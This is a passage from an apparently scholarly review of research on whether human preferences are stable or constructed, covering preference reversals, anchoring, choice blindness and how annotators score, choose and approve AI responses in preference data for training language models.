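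Experienced gamblers were no more consistent than students. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, including between gambles on which they could expect to lose money.

These experiments make it very hard to believe that choices and prices are both unbiased measures of the same underlying values, but they do not show that people had no preferences beforehand. Perhaps people's choices were accurate and only their prices were distorted, in which case the reversal is a measurement artefact. Or perhaps people had clear views about money and risk but no fixed way of weighing one against the other, and each task led them to weigh the two differently. The claim that preferences are constructed fits the second explanation better.

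### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

If a task can influence a price by drawing attention to the prize, an irrelevant number might influence it too. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 MBA students about products such as a cordless keyboard, a bottle of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then named the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy something. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

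Yet the students' prices were consistent with one another. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because something arbitrary sets the general level of a person's prices and the person then prices later items consistently with the earlier ones.

They found the same pattern with experiences that have no market price. In one experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. A researcher who looked only at how the payments rose with duration would see a consistent dislike of the noise and might conclude that people knew in advance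 what a minute of it was worth to them.

The same thing could happen when an annotator scores AI responses from 1 to 7. If the first response she sees comes with a suggested score of 6, she may score the rest generously but still rank them sensibly. Her scores would look too high next to another annotator's. Choosing between two responses avoids this particular problem because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores.

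The evidence for anchoring on arbitrary numbers is shakier than the evidence for preference reversals. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). People who had considered the higher offer again asked for more, but the difference was smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. The three economists also calculated how much anyone should believe a surprising result from a single experiment. If researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance, the probability that a significant result is true is

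(power × prior) / (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

Here the prior is the probability, judged before the experiment, that the effect exists, and power is the chance that the experiment detects the effect if it exists. With a prior of 10% and power of 80%, one significant result raises the probability to 64%. If a second experiment with the same power then finds nothing significant, the probability drops to about 27%. These figures depend on a guess about the prior, and the calculation treats an effect as either present or absent, though the real question may be how large it is.

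Other attempts have given mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis, found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, pooled several dozen studies and found a moderate average effect. So irrelevant numbers probably influence some prices, but a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard is not typical.

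### Do people find their preferences with practice?

Plott still believed that people have stable preferences after he failed to eliminate the reversals. His discovered preference hypothesis implies that Lichtenstein and Slovic mostly studied people who had not yet had enough practice and feedback to know what they wanted. He expected people to learn their own preferences first, and only later to take into account that others were choosing sensibly too.

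One test is to give people practice. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price gambles in repeated auctions. Collins and James (2015), who review this work, write that reversals had survived all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method, but that Cox and Grether made them less common. Plott predicted this result, which counts against the view that people will always price long shots too high.

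But people can become consistent without discovering anything about themselves. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids for a lottery moved towards the market price from the previous round. They already knew the lottery's odds and prizes, so they could learn nothing new about it from that price and may just have been copying the market.

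Itamar Simonson offers a different defense of stable preferences in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He argues that people have inherent preferences, dispositions to like certain things even before they encounter them. Someone may be disposed to enjoy a new kind of device without ever having thought about it. He also objects that researchers tend to choose experiments that are likely to show preferences being constructed. They present options that are close in value and vary the context, which makes any influence of context easy to see but gives preferences that would survive a change of context little chance to appear.

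The complaint fits Lichtenstein and Slovic rather well, since they matched the expected values of the gambles in each pair. We wouldn't expect many reversals between a 99% chance of $4 and a 33% chance of $2. So the reversals they found are evidence about close decisions in which people trade off different advantages, and they don't show how often people reverse their preferences in general.

Inherent preferences are hard to detect before people act on them. A man who tries a firm pillow and likes it may have been disposed to like it all along, or he may have got used to it. A researcher would have better evidence of an inherent preference if she could predict which pillow he would like from something she measured before he tried any, and if the prediction held however she asked the question.

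Cox and Grether's participants got feedback from auctions, and a man who tries a pillow finds out whether he sleeps well. Annotators rarely get either kind of feedback, so we can learn little from these cases about how practice affects them.

### Scoring and choosing AI responses

AI developers face the same choice of method as the gambling researchers. They can ask an annotator to score each response separately, or to pick the better of two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods and reported that the answers disagreed about 60% of the time. That figure is correct under the paper's definition of disagreement, but it overstates the problem.

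Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that was weak even for its time. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, earned $18 an hour. Thirteen of them scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose between the responses in a pair or called them equal. The researchers combined three annotators' answers for each item and checked whether the response that the first group scored higher was also the one that the second group chose.

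The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This can happen when two responses both score 6 but an annotator who saw them side by side would slightly prefer one. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about one in three of the pairs for which both picked a winner.

Even those contradictions may not come from the change of method, because different people did the scoring and the choosing. To measure how much people disagreed when the method stayed the same, Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others. They gave full marks for a match and half marks when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same marking gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%, when scores are compared with choices. So scores matched choices about as well as one annotator's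 choices matched the majority choice of three others. A combined answer from three people should be less erratic than one person's answer, so the change of method may still have lowered agreement. But most of the 60% mismatch probably reflects ties and ordinary disagreement between people.

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to explain some of their answers. In one case, annotators choosing between responses preferred a dense one and found the alternative dull, while those scoring responses marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. In another case, the scorers favoured the denser response and the choosers cared more about accuracy. Annotators may well attend to different things under the two methods, as the gamblers did, but these examples don't show which method favours density, because their results conflict.

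Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a better test by having the same people use both methods. They gave 33 computer science graduate students 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student scored about 80 responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same student saw those responses in 40 pairs, in a new order, and chose the better response in each pair or neither. Two students labelled each item, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could also compare different people using the same method.

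| Comparison | Same result | One tie, one winner | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: different people, scoring and choosing | 40.6% | 45% | 14.2% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: same person, scoring and choosing | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% |

When students chose between two responses, they picked the one they had scored lower 12% of the time. Two students choosing between the same responses disagreed 19% of the time, so changing the method produced fewer contradictions than changing the person. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and choosing may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing, since the people and the responses stayed the same.

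That conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence, because no student used the same method twice. Even someone with a settled preference, like Ana, sometimes contradicts herself on close comparisons when the method stays the same. If these students would have picked a different winner 10% of the time when asked to choose again, the change of method explains almost none of the disagreement between their scores and choices, whereas if the rate were 2%, it explains most of it. The preference datasets PRISM and PluriHarms give only a rough estimate of this baseline, because their participants judged similar prompts rather than identical ones. The best design would have each annotator score twice and choose twice, with enough time between sessions to forget the earlier answers.

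Scoring can still help to interpret choices. The students chose the first response in 43% of pairs and the second in 37%. This difference probably reflects quality rather than a tendency to favour whatever came first, because the students had also given the first responses slightly higher scores when they saw each response alone. Someone like Carla, who often picks whichever reply comes first, would have no reason to give it a higher score on its own.

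Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing produces more reliable labels than scoring, although developers often assume it does. Two students agreed with each other about equally well under either method. Only about a quarter of the items that provoked strong disagreement under one method did so under the other, but with just two people per item, some of the difference between methods must be due to chance.

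The feedback method can also affect which AI model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both given by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, and then had people compare the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the scores-based one, and 45.1% with the choices-based one. When people judged by scoring, the scores-based reward model raised the win rate by 5 percentage points and the choices-based one raised it by 4.3.

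The reward model trained on choices was ahead by about six points when tested with choices and behind by less than one when tested with scores. With 553 prompts, chance typically moves a win rate by around two points, so the smaller difference is well within chance and the larger one is only fairly convincing. A developer would therefore have had some reason to prefer the model trained on choices after testing with choices, but no reason to prefer either model after testing with scores.

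### Rewording the question about a game

A training algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices, and it learns the wrong values if they use a different rule. The usual solution is to look for a more accurate rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change people's answers by getting them to follow the rule that the algorithm assumes.

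Their participants judged a delivery van as it moved around a grid. Each move usually costs a point, a coin gains one, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants saw two short paths, usually of three moves each, and picked one. They could judge a path by its score so far. Or they could judge it by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best play:

regret = best score available from the start − (score so far + best further score available from the end)

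Suppose the best score available from the start is 42. One path collects two coins in three moves, for a score of −1, but leads away from the destination, so the van can earn at most 41 more. The other collects nothing, for a score of −3, but heads straight for the destination, so the van can earn up to 45 more. The path with the coins ranks higher under the score rule because −1 is greater than −3. The direct path ranks higher under the regret rule because its regret is 42 − (−3 + 45) = 0, compared with 42 − (−1 + 41) = 2 for the path with the coins.

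In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some people the score of each path and others its regret, without telling them to use it. The analysis covered 39 people who saw scores, 43 who saw regret and 42 who saw neither. Choices matched the score rule 75.3% of the time among people who saw scores and 48.6% among those who saw neither. They matched the regret rule 75.8% of the time among people who saw regret and 55.9% among those who saw neither. Developers couldn't display these numbers in real annotation, since they would already need to know the values they were trying to learn.

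In another experiment, 10 people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with corrections. Their later choices shifted clearly towards the rule they had learned. But the trained groups were also asked a different question from the control group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the group trained on scores was asked which path had the highest score so far. That second question has a factual answer, which a person can give without preferring the path. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

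A third experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers towards the score rule by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift answers towards the regret rule, perhaps because the answers of people asked only which path they preferred were already fairly close to it.

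| What changed | People per group | Shift towards score rule | Shift towards regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training and question, same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training and question, new game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Wording only | 9 | Small | Not significant |
| Wording only, game with random tunnels | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

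The regret training also didn't carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. People trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on scores, but they averaged only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult", so fatigue seems at best part of the explanation.

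In the last experiment, tunnels moved the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to make people consider both where the van ended up and the points it had earned. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it did shift people's choices significantly towards the regret rule, which was not the aim. Changing a few words can evidently alter the labels in ways their writer doesn't foresee.

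The significant results in the smaller experiments deserve some caution. The statistical tests compared hundreds of judgments, but these came from only nine or ten people in each group, and one person's judgments tend to be similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also discarded many participants who misunderstood the game or preferred a path that ended at a sheep, including 33 of the 60 people in the first wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they dropped nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned about regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

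### Whose preferences were these?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function, which assigns points to outcomes and here stands for what a person values. But they taught every participant the reward function before asking for any judgments. Participants learned what coins, roads and sheep were worth, practised on maps, and had to pass a test on what they had learned. Even the control groups, who said which path they "preferred", were working with values that the experimenters had given them.

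Everyone knew the same point values, but people still gave different labels when the display, the training or the question changed. Because the experimenters also knew the values, they could check how well an algorithm recovered them from the labels. The algorithm often did better when people followed the rule it assumed. It did worse after the training on scores, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical difficulty in recovering values under that rule.

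The experiments can't show that people's own values stay the same when the question changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues never measured what participants valued outside the game, before or after the judgments. An annotator comparing two replies to a panicking speaker has no table of points to consult. If a developer asks her which reply shows better judgment instead of which she prefers, she might express the same values differently, or she might think of a consideration she had overlooked and form a new preference. These experiments give no way to tell which has happened.

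These experiments show that people can follow a rule without much believing in it. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). They averaged 4.2, while the group trained on regret averaged 6.3 for its own rule. Both groups had shifted clearly towards the rule they learned, so a developer who saw only the labels could not have told that one group had serious doubts about it. Paid annotators have a further reason to keep such doubts to themselves, since following the instructions is part of the job.

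## Studies that ask people to approve a ready-made choice or statement

In a ratification study, researchers show people a ready-made choice or statement, often presented as their own, and ask them to accept, explain or correct it. People accept a surprising amount that they neither chose nor wrote. They explain choices they didn't make, defend moral views they had just rejected, and prefer an AI's account of their political opinions to the one they wrote themselves. Approving something is a different task from choosing it, and people can make mistakes in approving for reasons that have little to do with how they choose, so these results don't show that they had no preference to begin with.

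### Swapping faces by sleight of hand

The best-known procedure comes from stage magic. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

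For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the other face in the pair. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant picked up a picture of the woman they had just rejected. The picture was out of sight for about two seconds. For comparison, participants also explained three of their genuine choices.

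People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, and finally described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Counting all these claims, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. If the experimenters had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have added only one detection to the original 46, so people who noticed something evidently didn't always volunteer it.

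Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness, meaning that people fail to notice when the option they rejected is presented as the one they chose. Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, for instance praising a smile while looking at a solemn woman. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of genuine choices. An annotator's fluent explanation of a label is therefore weak evidence of why she chose it.

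The experimenters were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if asked to look for them. The 13% is the rate at which people catch a false record when they have no reason to check it, and it varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% of swaps between sad ones, including those they reported afterwards.

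### Reversed answers about morals and politics

Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. In their 2012 study, Hall and colleagues tried the trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale.

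The survey had two pages on a clipboard. When participants folded the first page over the back, a paper slip carrying some of the statements stuck to glue there and came off. This exposed reversed versions of those statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. Participants read the statement aloud, the experimenter summed up their supposed position ("so you do agree that..."), and they explained it.

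Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. These figures include a few reversals that participants claimed only later to have doubted. They caught more reversals when their original rating was more extreme, but even when they had marked 1 or 9, they missed 31%. According to raters who didn't know the original answers, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

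These results are harder to explain by poor memory than the results with faces. A woman who opposes surveillance doesn't need to remember what she marked on the form, because she can disagree with the sentence she has just read aloud. Hall and colleagues consider whether people who miss a reversal have no real attitude on the subject. They find this unattractive because it would mean that half of all Swedes had no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues. That is a weak reason to reject the idea, since Converse reached a more drastic conclusion about American opinion on power and housing. A better reason is that people can have considerations on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman argue. Someone who worries about both privacy and terrorism can sincerely argue for either answer, and the experimenter has just told her which one to explain.

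During the 2010 Swedish general election, the same group asked 162 people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. Another 47 kept their own answers, and the experimenters excluded two people because the added sheet fell off.

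On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 of the 12 answers. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those, usually saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter and the participant then counted how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants the total went against their original position, and all of them accepted it as their own. Their acceptance is less impressive than it sounds, because the total followed from the sheet by simple counting, so anyone who accepted the sheet had little choice about the total. On average, participants had also never discussed nearly three of the altered answers.

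When the experimenter asked again about voting, people with altered sheets had moved an average of 16 mm along a 100 mm line towards the false total, compared with 2 mm in the control group. One in ten had switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% had gone from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The study's headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides also includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The second question came only minutes after the false feedback, so these results don't show whether people go on preferring what they have wrongly accepted. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also examined that question in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

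American voters accepted most of the false answers presented to them as their own, but their overall view of the candidates did not measurably change. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits by marking a line that ran from one candidate to the other. The analysis covered 122 people, most of them Clinton supporters. For 69 of them, the experimenter secretly moved marks towards the middle. This group corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When told that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% of them gave reasons why, about the same as the 90% of the control group who justified their own genuine scores. However, the gap between the candidates' competence ratings was about the same in both groups.

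Many of these explanations were compatible with what people had originally marked. One man had marked experience 94% of the way towards Clinton. When shown a mark at 59%, he said that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. He could have believed that all along and still have thought Clinton far more experienced. "Open-minded" is also a flattering description, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have objected to being called "wishy-washy".

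In an online version, 405 people each had five answers altered, and this time they corrected 41% of the altered answers. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people readily believe a website has saved their answers wrongly, but don't expect answers on paper to change. The online participants were also told to review their answers, and they didn't have to defend each one aloud. Any of these differences could have raised the correction rate, and the design doesn't separate their effects.

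### Swapped AI responses

Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) applied the procedure to the kind of comparison annotators make. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All were fluent in English and had approval rates of at least 95% on earlier work. Each participant judged 20 pairs of AI responses, drawn at random from a pool of 300 pairs in Anthropic's published preference data. Each response was 50 to 500 characters long, and the left-right order within each pair was random.

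Participants read the conversation, saw two responses side by side and selected the better one. On half the trials, after a 0.8-second pause, they saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. Six of these ten pages showed the response the participant had selected, and the other four showed the rejected one. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other response, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

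Participants did not detect 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, which is probably a little too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent when they came from only 50 people. If everyone had the same 9% chance of catching each of their four swaps, about 34 people (0.91⁴, or 69%) would have caught none. The actual number was 39, so the catches were probably somewhat concentrated in a few attentive or outspoken participants.

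In a questionnaire after the task, nine of those 39 people described the swapping, though they had not objected to it at the time. Counting the 11 who had objected at least once, 20 people, or 40%, showed some awareness of it.

Wu also used language models to sort the 200 justifications by which response they seemed to describe. The models were not given information about whether a participant had detected the swap. Four models classified every justification, and three more reviewed the cases in which people seemed to have accepted the swapped text. Wu reports a manual check of the first round.

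| Category | What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | That this was not the response they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Recall | Reasons that fit the response they had really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | Reasons that fit the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Generic | Vague praise that could apply to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant in the Accepted category compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other explanation, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about the object's brightness.

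Such cases make up only about a fifth of the swaps. In the Recall category, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while looking at the wrong text. Wu takes this as a sign that they had implicitly detected the swap, but they may also have decided what to write before the page changed and never properly read the new text. Either way, they still had some of their original reasons in mind, which one would not expect if they had clicked at random. The Generic answers are weak evidence of anyone's preferences, since a person might write "Good response. I like it" just to get through the page.

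### What the 91% measures

Wu concludes that the context in which developers ask for preferences shapes those preferences in ways that annotators can't detect. The other experiments on question format give some support to the claim that context shapes preferences. But the swap experiment is a poor test of it, because participants judged the two texts and clicked on a response before anything was swapped, so what they wrote on the next page couldn't change their reasons for choosing it.

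The 91% is the probability that someone accepts a false record of their choice. A developer would also want to know how often that person would choose differently if they saw the same two responses again. An annotator could in principle make the same choice every time and still miss every swap. The experiment didn't include a second choice, and Wu lists repeated testing as future work.

To report a swap, a participant has to remember the response she selected, read the new page closely enough to notice the difference, and say so. If, for illustration, 60% of people remember well enough, half of those notice, and 30% of those who notice say so, then participants report 9% of swaps (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). None of these rates measures whether a person had a settled preference. Ana, who really does prefer warm replies, could miss a swap because she skims the page, while Carla, who has no view and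 usually picks the first reply, could catch it because she has a good memory for wording.

Memory is a serious obstacle here. After a dozen short exchanges on unrelated subjects, a participant can easily forget which of two answers said what, and she can't compare them again when only one is on the page. If both were decent, the one she sees looks like one she might well have chosen. Many of the pairs were probably also close, since participants agreed with the labels already in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

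A participant who does remember may still be right to trust the page. Suppose that one page in a hundred shows the wrong response, because of a stray click or a software fault, and that her memory is right nine times in ten. If her memory contradicts the page, the probability that the page is wrong is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

or about 8%. She should usually conclude that she has misremembered. If she thought that one page in five was wrong, the same calculation would give 69%. This may be part of the reason why Strandberg and colleagues found more corrections online than on paper.

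Swap studies give some information about how firm a preference is. Hall and colleagues found in 2012 that people with more extreme ratings caught more reversals, although extreme ratings also moved further when reversed, which made the change easier to see. A person who cares a lot about accuracy would probably have balked at calling Lucifer a planet. So some of the missed swaps probably reflect weak preferences, but we can't tell how many from the 91% figure.

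### People who noticed and said nothing

There is good evidence that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and explain some of their choices. Eight of the pictures they had to explain were ones they had rejected. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to speak, and a camera measured the width of their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised.

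Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30 pairs. They correctly marked 84% of the swaps and wrongly marked only 3% of the other pairs, so they weren't guessing. The ten people who had never objected during the experiment identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it afterwards.

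Nine of the ten silent participants said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten also said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. A researcher with only the recordings would have concluded that these participants sincerely believed they had chosen those pictures. Participants who had reported some swaps but not others often said they had blamed a wrong key press or a computer error.

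Identifying swaps afterwards doesn't prove that a person noticed them at the time. Someone who has just learned about the trick might look at a pair, remember which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain, and work out that they differ. The pupil measurements are some evidence that people noticed at the time, because pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for genuine choices even when the participant said nothing. But a pupil can widen before a person is aware of anything wrong. For the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, there were too few measurements to tell whether pupils had responded.

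| Material and year | People with altered answers | Altered answers reported or corrected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards, 2005 | 118 | 13% |
| Moral principles on paper, 2012 | 81 | 34% |
| Moral issues on paper, 2012 | 79 | 49% |
| Swedish election policies on paper, 2013 | 113 | 22% |
| Candidates' traits on paper, 2020 | 69 | 12% |
| Candidates' traits online, 2020 | 405 | 41% |
| Photographs on a computer, 2025 | 41 | 56% |
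| AI responses online, 2026 | 50 | 9% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows comes from how the researchers counted. Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as reported if the participant clearly and explicitly referred to the original picture. Wu required the participant to state that the page showed the wrong response. If he had counted all 69 justifications in his Recall category, the share of swaps reported for AI responses would have been 43.5% instead of 9%. That is an upper limit, because some of those justifications may have matched the original response without clearly referring to it. Photographs are also easier to remember than paragraphs, and eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than four.

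Wu knows of the findings on covert detection but considers them immaterial to RLHF. He argues that platforms record only labels, so an annotator who notices a swap and says nothing produces the same corrupted training data as one who doesn't notice. This would be true if something changed her label after she gave it. But nothing does in ordinary annotation, so her original choice goes into the dataset whether or not she would have noticed a swap. Whether people notice also matters for what we conclude about them, because someone who notices and keeps quiet still knows which response she chose.

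The experiment is more worrying for developers who rely on annotators to catch mistakes. Wu mentions one such mistake in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings given by an AI model, where correcting a scoring error changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the error only by inspecting the data months after its release. If a similar error reversed human labels and the developer asked annotators to confirm them one response at a time, many would probably confirm the wrong ones. Showing both responses again and asking for a new choice would be a much better check.

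Even so, the 9% may not apply to professional annotation. Wu points out that many platforms keep both responses on the screen throughout, and that annotators usually don't have to write justifications. These differences might make people either more attentive or more inclined to defend what they are shown.

### Preferring an AI's version of one's opinion

People also approve statements that they know they didn't write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each, drawn from a pool of 100. Participants rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own version of the paragraph, based on the rating alone, the list of reasons or the participant's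 full paragraph, depending on the trial.

Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They then said which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI's version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%) and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Everyone had already written a paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's version to save themselves the work.

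People preferred the AI's version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases. In 1,477 of those 2,835 (52.1%), or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. In the other cases where they preferred it, they must have had different reasons, and a person can easily think a paragraph is better written without finding it truer to her views.

The AI's version gave other people a somewhat different impression of the writers. Röttger and colleagues had about 10,000 readers rate the paragraphs without telling them that an AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and readers found the text 23.4 points more informative. Most writers had said they wouldn't want an AI to make their views seem more extreme. The researchers warned some of a new group of 669 writers that this tends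 to happen, but the warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

### Better expression or a borrowed opinion

One reading of these results is that the AI expressed an opinion the writers already had, so they were right to say its version reflected their opinion better. Many people find it hard to put their views into words. A woman who rates her support for a proposal at 85 out of 100 may write a hesitant paragraph that sounds more like 65. If the AI's version sounds like 80, readers will find it more extreme than hers, but it is closer to what she thinks.

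The other reading is that the writer adopted an opinion the AI supplied. An AI given only a rating of 85 has to invent all the reasons. The writer may read an argument about energy security that had never occurred to her, find it convincing and feel that it was what she meant all along. The Swedish voters who explained policies they had rejected show that people can quickly produce sincere-sounding reasons for a position. But the British writers knew which paragraph was theirs and could reject the other, so their approval, unlike the voters' explanations, doesn't depend on a false record.

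A later experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives ambiguous evidence for adoption. They had an AI write several drafts for each of a new group of writers, and picked the draft that a trained model predicted would come closest to the stance in the writer's own paragraph. This reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. If people liked the AI's text because it was faithful to their views, they should have liked these drafts more, but the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. But the chosen drafts also came across as less clear and less confident, which could explain the drop by itself. And if the writer's own paragraph had understated her view, a draft closer to it would have understated it too.

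A first, rough check is to compare readers' ratings of each paragraph with the rating the writer gave at the start. If the AI's paragraph comes closer than the writer's own, the AI probably expressed her position better. But a reader's 80 may not mean the same as a writer's 80. The ratings also measure only how strongly she agrees, not her reasons, which make up most of the paragraph.

To tell whether an AI paragraph expresses people's existing opinions or changes them, researchers would need to question people before and after they see it, and assign them at random to different texts. They would first ask participants how far they agreed with the proposal and with arguments for and against it. One group would then be asked to approve a paragraph based on energy security, another would be asked to approve one based on lower bills, and a third would only write their own. A few days later,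 everyone would answer differently worded questions without seeing any paragraph. If the AI had only expressed what people already thought, they should be more likely to approve a paragraph if they had agreed with its argument at the start, and their later answers should match those of the third group. If they had adopted the AI's opinion, the first two groups would approve whichever paragraph they received and later give its argument as their own. The initial questions might themselves introduce people to new arguments, so a random half of each group should skip them.

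## Studies of whether choosing or training an AI changes later preferences

People who have just chosen between two things they liked about equally tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Jack Brehm reported this in 1956, and psychologists have since found it with foods, jobs, smells and holiday destinations. If the same is true of annotators, giving a preference label changes the annotator's own tastes, which is the after-effect claim. But the usual experiment can produce this pattern even when nobody's preferences have changed.

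### Ratings that move while preferences stay put

Psychologists call the usual experiment the free-choice design. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated the same, and then rate all the items again. The researcher calculates the spread, which is how far the chosen item rose relative to the rejected one:

spread = (second rating − first rating of the chosen item) − (second rating − first rating of the rejected item)

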